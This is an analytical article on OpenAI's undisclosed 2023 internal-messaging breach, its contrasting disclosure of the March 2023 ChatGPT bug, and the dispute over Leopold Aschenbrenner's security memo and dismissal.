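# OpenAI's undisclosed 2023 breach and the dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

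## What OpenAI had to protect in 2023, and who ran it

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. In early 2023 a hacker got into its internal messaging and took details of its technology. Executives told employees that April but did not tell law enforcement or the public. The public learned of the breach in July 2024 from a New York Times article, which also ran in The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*. In April 2024, three months before the article, OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who had shown board members a memo on the company's security. He thought that security was "egregiously insufficient" against theft by foreign actors. He says the memo was a major reason for his dismissal, and that the company's main charge against him was leaking a different document. OpenAI says the concerns he raised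 did not lead to his departure. These events can be read as a company being ordinarily discreet about a limited break-in and later parting with an employee over its confidentiality rules, or as a company keeping unwelcome news about its security from people who needed it and punishing the man who passed it on.

### What there was to steal

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and most of the cost of a model goes into finding them. The weights are stored in files. Anyone who copies those files needs little besides chips to run the model, and can retrain it to remove the refusals its developer built in. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the dismissed researcher compared stealing the weights of a future superintelligent system to making a replica of the atomic bomb.

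Algorithmic secrets are unpublished knowledge of how a company designs and trains its models, including which methods worked, which failed and which settings mattered most. A thief who has them still needs the chips, the data, the engineers and months of training, but can skip the failed experiments. Aschenbrenner roughly estimates that each year's improvement in methods is worth about half an order of magnitude of computing power, or a little over a threefold increase. On that estimate, a rival whose methods are two years behind needs ten times the computing power to match the leader, about thirty times at three years and a hundred times at four, unless it steals the leader's methods.

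Patel pressed him on this, asking why Chinese researchers would not find the valuable idea themselves if it fits on the back of a napkin. And if it depends on a few gifted people's intuition, there is nothing to copy, and the thief would have to hire the people. Export controls add another difficulty, because a country with different chips may have to rewrite the code and make different trade-offs. Aschenbrenner answered that the knowledge comes in layers. One sentence can convey the basic approach, but somebody also has to get a great many details right. A thief therefore gains more if people have written those details down, and in 2023 OpenAI's staff wrote a good deal of them to one another in chat.

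Written know-how does get stolen. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI on behalf of China, according to *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a November 2026 Reuters report syndicated by NDTV.

Customer data includes account details, payment records and people's conversations with ChatGPT. A criminal can sell it or use it for fraud and blackmail, but it is of very little help in building a rival model. Its theft harms people outside the company, who can't protect themselves unless somebody tells them. According to the two people who described the 2023 breach to the Times, OpenAI's executives kept it from the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners.

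Staff discussion, the last and loosest of the four categories, is the one the hacker reached. The Star reports that he took details from an online forum where employees talked about the company's latest technologies, but did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and houses its AI. Such discussion can reveal who works on what and who has access to which systems, which would help with a second break-in. It can also contain fragments of algorithmic secrets. The phrase "only the messaging system" is therefore a fair description of where the hacker went but a poor guide to what he learned. He had read about GPT-4, the company's flagship at the time, but he had no copy of it or any other OpenAI model to run.

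Even the theft of a model might have mattered less in 2023 than the alarm suggests. Aschenbrenner told Patel that weights were "a little bit less important right now", because it would not matter much if China stole GPT-4's. He wanted work on weight security to start early because he expected far more capable systems by 2027 and thought defences against a state would take years to build. Daniela Amodei, the president of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, told the Times in mid-2024 that theft of her company's latest model would probably not do society great harm. The industry has long since overtaken the models they were both discussing. Aschenbrenner was more concerned about algorithmic secrets, whose importance he thought people already underrated. A staff forum may well contain such secrets.

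### A nonprofit board over a commercial company

In 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI. Its board oversaw the commercial business that employed the researchers and raised the money, and it could remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, as it briefly did that November. Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*, describes the competing commercial pressure. Altman was prepared to burn billions of dollars a year in pursuit of his goal, and that money had to come from investors such as Microsoft, who would expect new products ahead of Google's.

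OpenAI's directors were responsible for its mission, rather than for shareholders' interests as in an ordinary company. That mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine that can do anything the human brain can do) benefits humanity. Their responsibility included security, because OpenAI's promises about how it will use the technology are worth much less if a hostile government can copy it. The board needed to know whether the company could prevent others from obtaining its most dangerous products, though it did not need to approve every password policy.

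The board had few ways of finding out. Outside directors do not read the staff forum or inspect the servers, so they rely on what management shows them and what employees bring them directly. The board was also not wholly separate from management, since Altman and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, both sat on it. The arrangement works if executives are candid. At the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, former directors testified that Altman was not. They said they had removed him over a "pattern of behavior related to his honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. They were defending their own decision, and when Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether he was completely trustworthy, he replied "I believe so". The testimony concerns the board's relations with Altman in general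 and doesn't establish that anyone hid security problems from the directors.

Still, it explains why an employee's memo to board members could matter so much. Patel put both sides of the argument to Aschenbrenner. A manager might fairly complain that he had gone outside the regular chain of command. But a board whose task is to hold the company to its mission needs this kind of information, and it would be odd to treat the directors as outsiders. The argument depends largely on whether OpenAI's staff were free to go to the board without asking their managers first.

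### The superalignment team

Aschenbrenner worked on the superalignment team, not in security. OpenAI announced the team in July 2023 to find ways of steering AI systems more capable than people. At the time, companies steered their models mostly by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Aschenbrenner argued that a new method was needed because human raters can't tell whether a million lines of complicated code are any good, which makes their ratings meaningless. OpenAI pledged a fifth of its existing computing resources to the problem and aimed to solve it within four years.

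Sutskever and Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, led the team. Sutskever was also a co-founder of OpenAI, its chief scientist and a director, and he took part in the attempt to oust Altman. In May 2024 he announced that he was leaving, and Leike resigned within hours. Aschenbrenner had been on the team from the start. Before that he had worked in economics research and spent a year at the Future Fund, a charity that collapsed along with the cryptocurrency exchange of its backer, Sam Bankman-Fried. The Times calls him a technical program manager, while most other outlets call him a researcher.

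The team produced its first results in December 2023, in a paper on how people might supervise models smarter than themselves, according to Silicon UK. By the following May, the team no longer existed. Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, reports that Altman set up a Safety and Security Committee under his own leadership within weeks of dismantling the team. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI never kept the computing pledge. He had no responsibility for security when he wrote his security memo, and may not have known what the people in charge of it were doing. But he worked for the part of the company that took the prospect of very powerful AI most literally, so he had more reason than most to ask who could steal it.

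### Who hears bad news, and reasons for not telling them

A company that discovers a security problem can tell its staff, its board, the authorities or the public, and each can respond in ways the others can't. Staff can stop posting sensitive details in open channels. The board can demand a plan from managers or replace them. The authorities can trace an intruder, connect the break-in with others and warn other potential targets. Members of the public can protect their own accounts, switch to another company or press for regulation.

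A public announcement may also alert other hackers to a hole that engineers have not yet closed, while a confidential call to the FBI carries much less of that risk. So a company may have good reason to keep a breach from the public but not from the police. OpenAI's executives decided in 2023 that the breach was no threat to national security because they believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. They may have been right, but they reached that belief without asking law enforcement, which is better placed than a young software company to check it.

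Here, discretion means withholding information for a legitimate reason, such as security or an employee's privacy, while telling those who must act on it. For example, a company might keep quiet about an open flaw until its engineers have fixed it, but brief the board in the meantime. Suppression means withholding information, or penalising those who pass it on, because it is unwelcome, as when an executive keeps a damning audit from the directors so that a product can launch on time. Wilful ignorance means choosing not to learn something, as when an executive who suspects what an audit would find cancels it so that he has nothing to hide from the board.

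These cases can look identical from outside, since in each one somebody who might have known something doesn't. They differ in motive, which outsiders rarely see. Outsiders can sometimes see who was told and when, whether anyone acted on the information, and what happened to the person who brought it, so they have to base their judgment mostly on those facts.

Some bad responses to a warning don't fit any of the three headings. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times report from September 2026, describes two employees who emailed executives with concerns about the monitoring of new models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible for the models to come out on time. By the employees' account, management heard the warning and overruled it. That may be reckless, but the executives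 had the information and made a decision about priorities. Independent researchers told the same newspaper that OpenAI at first disregarded the flaws they reported, which comes closer to wilful ignorance. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the company takes such reports seriously and acted immediately on flaws the researchers raised.

### What the record consists of

The evidence is thin for such a public quarrel. The breach became known through a single Times article, which relied on two anonymous sources. The Times disclosed in the article that it was suing OpenAI over copyright. Still, there is little reason to doubt the core of the story, because OpenAI has since confirmed part of it. According to NDTV, the company told Reuters in 2026 that the hacker had accessed only Slack channels open to all staff.

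Aschenbrenner gives the fullest account of the memo and the dismissal in his conversation with Patel, which runs to more than four hours and spends about ten minutes on the dispute. His account calls for some caution because he was speaking to a friend, had published a series of essays that day arguing that AI laboratories were highly vulnerable to Chinese espionage, and was launching an investment firm based on the same view of AI. In his favor, he says he turned down close to a million dollars in equity because accepting it meant signing an agreement that would have limited what he could say, and he concedes that he had been undiplomatic and probably annoying. He refers only to "a major security incident", which the Times and Reuters link to the 2023 breach.

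OpenAI has given its side in only a few sentences. Its spokeswoman Liz Bourgeois told the Times that the company appreciated Aschenbrenner's concerns, that "this did not lead to his separation", and that it disagreed with many of his later claims. OpenAI's statement to Business Insider the month before, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Ex-OpenAI employee on why he was fired*, included only the disagreement. Woo and Palazzolo at The Information first reported the dismissal, citing one unnamed person, but could not say what Aschenbrenner had supposedly leaked. Reporting from 2026 adds some detail, including the memo's title, "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", which three people gave to Reuters.

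The documents would answer many of the open questions, but as of November 2026 no public copy seems to exist of the security memo, or of the formal warning that Aschenbrenner says HR gave him for sharing the memo with board members. The preparedness document, a separate brainstorming paper from 2023, is known mainly through his description. He sent it to three outside researchers, which OpenAI treated as a leak. He says that when he pressed the company to name the confidential part, it pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. OpenAI has not published its own version of that exchange.

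## The breach of early 2023 and who was told about it

The New York Times reported the breach on 4 July 2024. The fullest reprint is the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). The Times's two sources said that OpenAI executives told employees about the breach at an all-staff meeting in the San Francisco offices in April 2023, and also told the board. The executives did not tell the FBI, other law enforcement or the public.

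### The date and what the hacker took

The Times dates the intrusion only to "early last year", meaning early 2023. The staff meeting was in April, and several outlets conflated the two events. Tech.co's *OpenAI Secrets Were Stolen In 2023, But the Company Kept Quiet* (2024) says the hacker struck "last April", The Daily Beast's *OpenAI Was Hacked But Never Told FBI* says he accessed the forum in April 2023, and IoT World Today's *OpenAI Failed to Report 2023 Hack, No Customer Data Taken* refers to "the April 2023 breach".

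Dating the breach to April makes the company look quicker than the evidence allows. Staff heard about it within four weeks at most if the hacker got in during April, but they may have waited three months if he got in during January. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how long the executives had known by then. United Nations University's *The Hidden Threat to AI* credits the leadership with "swift action" in informing employees. That may be right, but judging it requires the date OpenAI discovered the intrusion, which neither the Times nor the company's statements to the press give.

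Without the date of the breach, it is also hard to judge how valuable the information the hacker read was. OpenAI released GPT-4, the model he read about, in March 2023. If he was in the forum before then, competitors had not yet seen the model. Tweakers' *OpenAI hield diefstal bedrijfsgeheimen verborgen*, a Dutch report on the Times article, does describe employees discussing unannounced services there. If he got in later, the model was already on sale, though engineers' discussions of a model contain much more than customers can learn by using it.

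OpenAI told Business Insider that the breach affected no source code repositories. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024) goes further and says the hacker could not reach training data, algorithms or results either. That is hard to reconcile with the Times's report about design details, because details about an AI system's design are largely details about its algorithms. More likely, he copied no code but could read what engineers had written about it.

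How much the hacker could learn depended on what OpenAI kept on Slack at the time. OpenAI says he reached only channels open to all staff. Five people familiar with its practices told Reuters, in a November 2026 report also carried by The Indian Express, that the company used to keep much of its research documentation on Slack and on GitHub, a service for storing code. It has since restricted access to sensitive work. OpenAI may already have kept its most valuable material in closed channels in 2023, in which case the hacker got less than the employees feared. No list of what he read has become public.

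### The staff and the board

Business Insider also wrote that OpenAI never mentioned the hack to anyone. This is wrong, because OpenAI told its whole staff at an all-hands meeting. The error matters because telling nobody would look much worse. The meeting was a poor way to keep the hack secret, since any employee there could repeat the news, and someone eventually talked to the Times.

The evidence that the board knew is fairly good. Both OpenAI and the two anonymous sources, whose account reflected badly on the company, said that it did. In Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach* (2024), a spokesperson said the company had told its board and employees in 2023 that it had "identified and fixed the underlying security issue". Jackson (2024) received nearly the same sentence by email for *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*. OpenAI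 spokeswoman Liz Bourgeois told the Times that the company had dealt with the incident and shared it with the board before Aschenbrenner joined. The reprint in The Star omits both the clause about the board and the end of Bourgeois's statement, so its readers could easily miss this evidence.

It is much less clear what the directors were told. A director who knew only that somebody had got into the company's Slack and that engineers had closed the hole could not question management properly. He would also need to know how the hacker got in, what he read, how long he was there and why the executives thought he was working alone. The public statements don't show whether the board received these details. As chief executive and chief scientist, Altman and Sutskever presumably knew more than the outside directors did.

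IoT World Today blames the board for not reporting the breach and notes that OpenAI has since replaced that board. The Times attributes the decision not to report it to the executives. Directors who knew about the breach could have pressed the company to call the FBI, so they may share some responsibility, but no source reports whether any of them suggested this.

### What the employees were afraid of

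The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported that the news made some employees fear that China or another foreign adversary could steal the company's AI technology. In 2023 the technology was mostly a tool for work and research, but they worried it might one day endanger American national security. They also questioned how seriously OpenAI took security, and the episode exposed divisions within the company about the risks of AI.

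They worried, as GZERO Media puts it, that if a private individual could get into OpenAI's systems, so could China. This seems right, since a state can do whatever a lone hacker can and usually much more. It also means that the executives' belief about the hacker, even if correct, was only partly comforting, because the less skill and money he had, the worse the break-in reflected on the company's defences.

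China could have been responsible, but there is no public evidence of Chinese agents in OpenAI's systems in 2023. The general fear was still reasonable. In June 2024, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, testified to Congress about Chinese hackers who had used his company's systems to attack federal government networks. That October, OpenAI disclosed that a suspected China-based group called SweetSpecter had posed as a ChatGPT user and emailed malware to OpenAI staff (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI said its security controls had stopped the emails before they arrived.

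Federal and California law forbid OpenAI to turn people away because of their nationality, so it could not respond to such fears by hiring fewer foreigners. Its head of security, Matt Knight, also told the Times that the company needed the best minds it could find, even though this "comes with some risks". It could still fix the security flaw and improve its security in general. OpenAI says it fixed the flaw but has not said publicly what it was, so outsiders cannot tell whether the same fix would have stopped a better-equipped intruder from getting in some other way.

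### How sure could OpenAI be about the hacker?

According to the sources, the executives did not tell the FBI because they took the hacker for a private individual who had "no known ties" to any foreign state.

A company investigating a break-in to its own systems may have logs showing which account the intruder used, where he connected from, when he was active and what he opened. If he wrote to the company to boast or demand money, it may have learned a lot more. But it cannot compel a hosting firm to name the customer who rented a server, and it has little chance of finding out whether the same server was used to attack other companies. Investigators with court orders and reports from other victims can do both.

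"No known ties" could mean that the hacker had no ties to a state or had hidden them well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 in every 100 intruders of this kind work for a state, and that a company's own inquiry would expose 3 of those 10. Of the 97 cases where the company found no ties, 7 would still involve a state, so a clean result would lower the chance of a state hacker from 10% to about 7%. If outside investigators could expose 8 of the 10, only 2 of the remaining 92 cases would involve a state, or about 2%. The real figures are unknown, but a clean result is weaker evidence when the search is less thorough, and OpenAI chose the weaker search by relying on its own inquiry instead of outside investigators.

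The executives may have had better evidence than a clean result, such as the hacker's name or messages in which he explained himself, and this could have justified their confidence. The published accounts don't indicate that they had either. By July 2024 the claim had also become firmer. Business Insider reports OpenAI as saying that the hacker was a private individual without government affiliation, whereas the Times's sources had said only that the executives believed this. Perhaps the company had learned more by then, or perhaps a paraphrase omitted the qualification.

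There is a further problem with the distinction between private and state hackers. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer who also runs a cybersecurity company, told Jackson that "state-backed cybercrime groups and mercenaries" were going after AI developers. A mercenary is a private individual, and may look like one to his victim. A hacker who really does work alone can still sell what he has taken to a government later. So even a correct answer to who broke in would not have told OpenAI where its secrets went. (Kolochenko also told ITPro that this was probably not the only incident, but the article gives no evidence for that, and he is in the business of selling protection.)

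In the executives' favour, the stolen information may not have been very dangerous in anyone's hands. In mid-2024 the Times found little evidence that the AI systems of the day were a significant risk to national security, and it cited studies by OpenAI and Anthropic that found them not much more dangerous than search engines. That is a reasonable argument for treating the theft as a commercial loss rather than an emergency, although companies report commercial theft to the police too. It does much less to show that the executives knew who the thief was.

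### Does it matter that no customer data was taken?

The executives' test, whether the thief took data about customers or partners, is a sensible guide to who needs an urgent personal warning. Customers can watch their accounts if their card details leak, but they have nothing in particular to do if their chatbot supplier loses some engineering notes. The test was also familiar, since breach notification laws mostly depend on whether personal data was taken.

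But it tests for only one kind of harm. OpenAI's most valuable property was its knowledge of how to build AI systems, and under a rule that counts only customer data, the company could treat the theft of all that knowledge as a private matter. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China to slow its progress in AI, and GZERO Media points out that Washington would have to change its approach if Beijing could take what it needed from companies with lax security. Officials deciding how much to rely on chip controls would want to know how easily outsiders got into the leading laboratories.

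Other developers had a practical interest in being told about the breach, although how much depends on how the hacker got in. If he exploited a flaw in a product that many companies use, or a trick that works on most office staff, a warning could have helped them. If OpenAI had misconfigured something, other developers would have learned little except that somebody was interested in AI companies' chat. In October 2026 a security startup said that it had broken into Anthropic's Slack channels, where staff were also discussing details of their models, according to the Reuters report in The Indian Express. The weakness was evidently not unique to OpenAI, though it would be a stretch to blame the Anthropic breach on OpenAI's silence three and a half years earlier.

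### For and against silence

There are respectable arguments for the executives' decision not to announce the breach publicly. An announcement draws other hackers to a security hole that is still open and reveals that the staff forum is worth reading. The thief may also learn from it that he has something he can sell. Reporters would have asked what he took, and an honest answer might have revealed more of it. The silence also left no identified victim outside the company exposed.

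These arguments are much weaker once the security hole is closed, which OpenAI says it did in 2023. When the Times story came out, the company acknowledged the incident to Fox Business in a single sentence that revealed no technical details or secrets. It could have published much the same sentence fifteen months earlier, soon after the staff meeting. It would have faced some bad press and perhaps awkward questions from investors, but avoiding bad press does not justify silence.

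OpenAI's decision not to tell the FBI is harder to defend than its decision not to tell the public. Tweakers notes that many companies report incidents like this one so that investigators can check whether hackers from a hostile state are behind them, and OpenAI had only its own opinion on that question. Reporting does have drawbacks, since investigators take up engineers' time and ask for logs, and a prosecution might reveal some of the facts in open court. Still, a company that expects its technology to become important to national security would normally want to know for certain whether a foreign government had been reading its staff's messages.

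The last argument against silence is that OpenAI was asking the public in 2023 to trust it to develop a technology it considered potentially dangerous. Knowing that an outsider had recently got into its internal messaging could have helped people decide whether to do so. This argument doesn't justify announcing every security incident, since every large company has them and few people want to read about each one. But this one involved the theft of information about OpenAI's main product, and was serious enough for executives to call the whole staff together.

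### The ChatGPT bug of 20 March 2023

OpenAI handled another security failure that spring very differently, explaining it in a post on its website, *March 20 ChatGPT outage*. The failure began with Redis, software that OpenAI used to store users' information for quick access, so that its servers did not have to check the main database for every request. The servers shared a pool of connections to Redis, and each connection worked like a pair of queues, one for requests and one for answers.

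If the server cancelled a request after it went in but before the answer came out, the answer stayed in the queue. The next request on that connection, perhaps from a different user, then picked up the leftover answer. Usually the mismatch only caused an error. But sometimes the leftover data was of the type the server expected, and the server passed one person's information to another.

At 1 a.m. Pacific time on Monday, 20 March, OpenAI made a server change that caused a spike in cancelled requests. Some users began to see the titles of other people's conversations, and possibly the first message of a new one. The company later found that the same bug might also have exposed payment information belonging to 1.2% of the subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, who were active during a nine-hour window. The information included names, email and payment addresses, card types and expiry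 dates, and the last four digits of card numbers, but not full card numbers.

OpenAI thought that very few people's details had actually reached a stranger, who would have had to open a misdirected confirmation email or visit the page for managing their own subscription at the wrong moment. The company gave only a percentage, 1.2% of an undisclosed total, so we can't tell how many people were at risk. Otherwise the post is a model disclosure. In it, OpenAI lists the exposed data, explains the fault and the repairs, apologises, and promises to work to "rebuild trust". OpenAI contacted the affected users and, on 24 March, four days after the bug appeared, announced the post on Twitter. ForkLog's *ChatGPT outage exposed subscribers' payment information* (2023) reproduces the message.

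It was apparently less open with regulators. Italy's data protection authority began an urgent investigation of ChatGPT on its own initiative (Liguori and Foco, 2023) and restricted the service on 30 March. In late 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million, mostly for other matters. According to Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces €15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025), €320,000 of that was for failing to notify the authority of the March exposure, which affected 440 users in Italy. A court in Rome annulled the whole order in March 2026. According to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), it did so on jurisdictional grounds and never examined whether OpenAI had broken the rules. The authority's finding therefore has no legal force, though no court has contradicted it on the facts.

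### What rule would explain both decisions?

The obvious explanation is the one executives reportedly gave, that OpenAI tells the public about an incident only when it involves customers' data. That is consistent with OpenAI publishing a detailed account of the bug, which exposed customers' data, and nothing about the hacker, who took none.

Both cases also fit a less flattering rule, that OpenAI tells the public what people will find out anyway. Users had noticed the bug themselves. Benzinga's *ChatGPT's March 20 Outage* recounts that the company shut the service down after reports that people were seeing one another's chat titles, so OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent. Nobody else outside OpenAI had noticed the hacker. The two cases differ both in whose data was at stake and in what outsiders could see, so it is impossible to tell which difference drove the decisions.

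OpenAI's disclosure that payment details had been exposed favours the kinder reading. The complaints that led to the shutdown were about chat titles, and OpenAI says it discovered the payment exposure through its own investigation. It could have kept quiet about that exposure, but it told the affected subscribers and published the percentage affected. One would expect this from a company that believes customers have a right to know about their own data, though OpenAI may also have judged that somebody would notice a stranger's name on a billing page.

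OpenAI's disclosure of the SweetSpecter attack in October 2024 fits neither rule very well. The attack targeted employees, and the company published it even though it reported no loss of customer data and the public had no obvious way of finding out. But the attack had failed, so disclosing it made OpenAI's defences look good. The disclosure also came three months after the Times article, by which time OpenAI may have changed its mind about how much to say. The case therefore can't establish what the company's rule was in the spring of 2023.

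OpenAI's disclosure of the March 2023 bug weakens the argument that describing a flaw is too dangerous. Once it had a patch, the company publicly explained the fault and named the software library responsible. A notice about the hacker could have been far vaguer. The dates in the Times account also leave open whether the executives already knew about the hacker on 24 March, when the company promised to rebuild its users' trust. If they did, they made that promise while withholding news of a second security failure from the same few months.

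OpenAI's executives knew about the breach and told their staff and directors, so on this episode alone they can be accused only of concealing it from outsiders. Not telling the public was defensible until the breach was fixed, and rather less so afterwards. Not telling the FBI is the hardest decision to defend, because it left their belief about the hacker untested, though nothing published so far shows that they stayed silent to avoid an unwelcome answer. If OpenAI is right that the board heard about the breach before Aschenbrenner joined the company, the directors already knew about it when he sent his memo.

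## The security memo of 2023 and the warning that followed

About two and a half hours into their conversation, Aschenbrenner told Patel that he wrote the security memo in 2023 for readers inside OpenAI. In it, he argued that the company could not protect its model weights or key algorithmic secrets from foreign actors. He showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of members of leadership, who mostly told him it was helpful. A few weeks later, what he calls "a major security incident" prompted him to share it with a couple of board members. Within days, he says, leadership made it very clear that they were unhappy he had done so. He also said that "apparently, the board hassled leadership about security", so he may have heard about the board's reaction second-hand.

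Aschenbrenner then received a formal warning, which he says HR gave him for sharing the memo with the board. He says the HR person told him that worrying about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party was racist and unconstructive. He conceded to Patel that he probably wasn't at his most diplomatic and could have been more politically savvy, but he thought the issue was really important, and the incident had worried him a great deal.

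Some retellings differ from Aschenbrenner's account. Hindustan Times says he wrote the memo after the incident, which would make it a reaction rather than an early warning. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI #8* that OpenAI did not respond to the memo, but Aschenbrenner says leaders read it and mostly liked it. The New York Times says he sent it to the board of directors, but he mentions only a couple of board members.

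Oddly, the first leaders to read the memo found it helpful. If they did, they were presumably displeased later because of who else had read it. But the HR person's reported complaint about racism was about the memo's content, which had apparently not bothered those leaders. Perhaps they had only been polite, or HR judged the memo more harshly. Aschenbrenner names none of these people. He describes what the HR person told him but does not quote the warning, so its official grounds could differ from that person's remarks.

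Worrying about a government's intelligence services is not in itself a view about an ethnic group, and thezvi calls the charge absurd. An HR department still has some reason to be careful, because a memo about Chinese spies can easily lead to suspicion of Chinese colleagues, and this one's reported title, "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", was provocative. Without the memo's text, it is impossible to say whether it cast suspicion on any of OpenAI's own staff.

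Other people's accounts of Aschenbrenner support his admission about his manner. Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*, interviewed more than a dozen of his friends, former colleagues and acquaintances, as well as investors and industry insiders. A current OpenAI researcher told her that he was never afraid to be "astringent at meetings" or to anger the higher-ups, which the researcher found alarming. A former employee called him "a bit abrasive". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who overlapped with him at OpenAI, was impressed by the same forwardness. Aaronson's proposal for marking ChatGPT's output as machine-written had stalled, and Aschenbrenner immediately offered to take charge of pushing it. Someone like that might well take a memo to the board when others would have let it drop, and might also annoy people enough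 to earn a warning about his conduct.

### When did Aschenbrenner join OpenAI?

Aschenbrenner's start date would help show whether the "major security incident" could have been the 2023 breach, which OpenAI's executives described to staff that April. No published source gives his start date. On his website, he mentions his time on the superalignment team but not when it began.

The best clue to when Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI is his equity. New employees at technology companies usually receive shares in stages, and the first batch becomes theirs only after a minimum period of service, known as the cliff. Aschenbrenner told Patel that OpenAI fired him "right before my cliff". His cliff was probably twelve months, the industry standard, because OpenAI did not shorten it to six months for new hires until April 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees,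 WSJ Says* (2025). Futurism's *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information* had reported the firing by 12 April 2024. If he had not completed a year by then, he started after about 12 April 2023. "Right before" suggests that he started not long after that date, perhaps in late April or May. This is all inference, and it assumes he had the usual terms.

His essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (Aschenbrenner, 2023), dated 29 March, also suggests that he had not yet joined OpenAI, because it discusses the company much as an outsider would. He puts its team for aligning very capable systems at about seven people and writes that, "from my understanding", OpenAI would love to hire more alignment researchers. An employee would not normally need that qualification, though a new one might have included it out of caution.

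The superalignment team's launch makes his start date slightly harder to establish. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced the team on 5 July, and Patel suggested to Aschenbrenner that it had just started when he went to OpenAI. Goldman also writes that he joined the newly launched team. Taken literally, this would mean he started in July, but then his cliff would have been three months away when OpenAI fired him, which is hard to call "right before". He may have joined the company in the spring and the team a little later, or the team may have begun work before OpenAI announced it.

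Aschenbrenner therefore most likely started between mid-April and early July 2023, and his remark about the cliff fits the earlier part of that period better. He could have attended the April staff meeting only if he joined in the second half of April, before the executives held it. He may well have heard about the breach from colleagues instead.

### Was the "major security incident" the 2023 breach?

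The Times, in the text carried by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, reported that Aschenbrenner had "alluded to the breach on a recent podcast". Bourgeois, OpenAI's spokeswoman, seemed to accept the connection when she disputed his characterisations of the company's security, "notably this incident". But she was answering questions from a newspaper that had already made the link, so her statement does not independently confirm it.

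The order of events in Aschenbrenner's account makes it difficult to link the incident he describes to the 2023 breach. He says the incident occurred a few weeks after he wrote the memo and shared it with colleagues and leaders. If he joined after 12 April and wrote the memo in his first week, the incident could hardly have happened before May. By then the breach was over, and the executives had told the whole staff about it.

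Aschenbrenner seems unlikely to have joined OpenAI early enough to write the memo, show it around and wait a few weeks before the breach that staff heard about in April. He would have had to be there by about February or March, and would then have passed a twelve-month cliff before he was fired. An earlier start might also mean that he was writing about his own employer as if he were an outsider on 29 March, and that OpenAI is wrong to say it had told the board before he joined.

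The incident Aschenbrenner described could still reasonably be the forum breach. He was speaking from memory, about a year later, in a very long conversation. Somebody who joined in May could have written a general memo about security and learned only afterwards that a hacker had been reading the staff forum. He might have said that the incident "occurred" when he meant that he found out about it. The Times reported that he sent the memo to the board after the breach, but that would be true whichever incident he had in mind.

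In Patel's transcript, the words "a major security incident" once carried a link. According to a footnote, the linked item "was not the major security incident Leopold was referring to", but the footnote doesn't identify the item. If the link was there when the interview came out on 4 June 2024, it cannot have led to the Times article, which appeared a month later. Patel or his editor may have guessed at an incident that was already public, such as the ChatGPT bug of March 2023, and removed the link when somebody corrected them. If they added the link after the Times article appeared, the footnote could be a denial that the breach was the incident. The page doesn't show which happened.

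The link is therefore unconfirmed, and the dates make a different incident more likely. If so, OpenAI had another, undisclosed security failure in 2023 that was serious enough for an employee to take it to the directors. The company's reply that it had handled the breach before Aschenbrenner joined would then have answered a complaint he had not made. If the incident was the breach, he gave the events in the wrong order, which is a reason to treat the rest of his account with more caution. The directors would also have already known about the breach, and would have learned from the memo only what one researcher thought of the company's defences.

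### Should he have gone to the board?

Patel raised with Aschenbrenner both the chain-of-command objection and the case for telling the board, and began to complain that OpenAI had treated sharing the memo as part of the leak. Aschenbrenner corrected him, saying that the leaking accusation concerned only the preparedness document and that the memo was a separate matter. By his account, then, OpenAI did not accuse him of leaking to its directors. He never answered the chain-of-command objection.

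There are good reasons to send most concerns through managers. A company's security staff may already know about a weakness, have ranked it against others and be halfway through fixing it. A researcher from another team who writes to the directors alarms them without giving them that context, and the security staff get no chance to reply. If every worried employee wrote to the directors, they would spend their limited time on whichever problem was described most forcefully. A memo about poor security could also help an attacker, and every copy in an outside director's email is another that could be stolen. Aschenbrenner doesn't explain how he sent his. If he sent it carelessly, OpenAI would have had a fair reason to warn him, regardless of what the directors learned from it.

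The case for giving staff direct access to the board is that managers otherwise control what directors hear about the managers' own performance. This was a concern at OpenAI. Helen Toner, a former director, said in 2024 that Altman had for years made the board's job very difficult by withholding information and sometimes lying, and that "we learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Fortune, 2024). She was justifying the board's attempt to remove him, so her account is not neutral. But directors who even suspected that Altman was withholding information or lying to them would have had good reason to welcome a memo from an employee.

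Aschenbrenner says he went to leadership first, which also counts in his favour. People who go over their managers' heads are usually criticised for giving the managers no chance to act, but a couple of OpenAI's leaders had apparently had the memo for weeks. That is not long to repair a company's security, and those leaders may have been working on it. Aschenbrenner says that when he raised security issues, people told him security was the company's number one priority, but that it lost out whenever it required serious resources or trade-offs. If he believed that in 2023, waiting longer would have seemed pointless to him.

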